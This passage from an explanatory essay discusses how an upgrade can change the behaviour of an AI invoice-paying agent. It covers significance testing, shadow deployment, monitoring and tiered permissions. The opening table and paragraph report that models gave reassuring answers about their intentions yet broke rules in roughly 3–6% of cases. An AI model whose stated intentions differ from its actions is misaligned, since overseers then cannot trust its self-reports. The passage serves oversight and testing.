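|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 100% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 94.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 93.8% |

Every model gave a reassuring answer when asked about its intentions, but the models acted differently. An agent that moved from Gemma to GLM would break the rules in 6.2% of cases instead of 2.9%. Rerunning the same model changed the result by less than one percentage point. The researchers also told the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its values had not, which made no significant difference.

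The study compares models from different developers, so an upgrade within one family might cause a smaller change. The 2.5-point gap between Gemma and DeepSeek was only just significant, and the study did not correct for multiple comparisons. It also concludes that a swap between GLM and DeepSeek preserves the agent's identity, because those two differed by only 0.7 points. But the confidence interval for that difference extends to 3.5 points, so the test could have missed a change larger than the 2.5 points it counts as drift elsewhere.

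A company should therefore decide in advance how much worse version 2 may be, and run enough tests to rule out anything beyond that. Suppose version 2 reads all 200 old bills correctly. The highest error rate p that would still produce this result 5% of the time is:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

p ≈ 1.5%

If the agent handles 10,000 bills a year, an error rate of 1.5% would mean 150 mistakes. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, version 2 would have to read 2,995 bills without an error. A perfect score on 200 bills could justify letting the agent make small payments, but it is weak evidence for allowing large ones.

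The company can gather more evidence by running version 2 on live bills. *Wactorz* (2026), which describes a system for agents on sensors and other small devices, runs a new model version in "shadow" next to the active one. Both receive the same inputs, but nobody acts on the new version's output. A promotion policy sets the measure of success, the required margin, and the minimum number of days and labelled examples before the new version can take over. The company could use the same method to test how well the invoice agent reads amounts with version 2. Long tasks are harder to test this way because version 2's tool calls would have real effects if the harness carried them out. Once the two versions choose different actions, the company needs a simulated finance system to continue the comparison.

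Some earlier evidence remains valid after an upgrade. *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) proposes a version record that identifies which results still apply and which checks to repeat. For the invoice agent, a test showing that the gateway refuses payments above €500 would still apply because the gateway has not changed, but the test of how accurately the model reads bills would need repeating.

Otsuka and colleagues want the comparison to continue after deployment. They define identity as an ongoing relationship between what an agent declares and what others observe it doing, with a confidence score that falls as the two diverge. This could catch changes that no version label records, such as a fault in the provider's serving software, without relying on the provider's honesty. But they give no formula for the score, and small changes take time to detect.

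Suppose the agent handles 100 bills a day and its error rate rises from 1% to 3%, so that it makes about three errors a day instead of one. Even at the old rate, about 8% of days would have three or more errors, so one such day is weak evidence that the rate has risen. Over a week, the difference would be clear, with about 21 errors instead of seven, but by then the agent would have made about 14 extra mistakes. Some errors would also go unnoticed until a supplier complained. Monitoring is therefore a useful addition to testing before an upgrade, but a poor replacement for it.

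### When a risk-based rule is cheaper

Strict binding stops the agent after every model change until somebody approves the new version. Let C be the cost of testing and delay, p the chance that the new version has a serious fault that testing would catch, and L the loss before the company would otherwise notice. Strict binding is worth its cost when:

p × L > C

If C is €2,500 and p is 5%, the break-even loss is:

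€2,500 ÷ 0.05 = €50,000

Suppose the gateway limits the agent to €5,000 a day and the company would notice a serious fault within five days. The agent could lose at most €25,000, so a lighter rule would be cheaper than strict binding. With a daily limit of €50,000, it could lose up to €250,000, and strict binding would easily pay for itself. The figures are invented and p is hard to estimate, but the calculation shows that a low payment limit can make strict binding unnecessary.

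Otsuka and colleagues similarly suggest researching tiered checks, with strong credentials only where the risk is high. They also warn that nobody has measured what it would cost to verify every small interaction across a large number of agents. For the invoice agent, a tiered rule might look like this:

| Permission | After a model change |
|---|---|
| Read bills and purchase orders | Keep it, and log the new version |
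| Pay known suppliers up to €500 | Keep it at a lower limit until version 2 passes the tests |
| Make larger payments, or pay a new supplier | Suspend it until a person approves version 2 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Suspend it until a person approves version 2 |

The company should sort permissions by the harm they could cause, which is not always obvious from the action itself. For example, changing a supplier's bank details sends every later payment to the new account, even though the change itself moves no money and may look like routine data entry.
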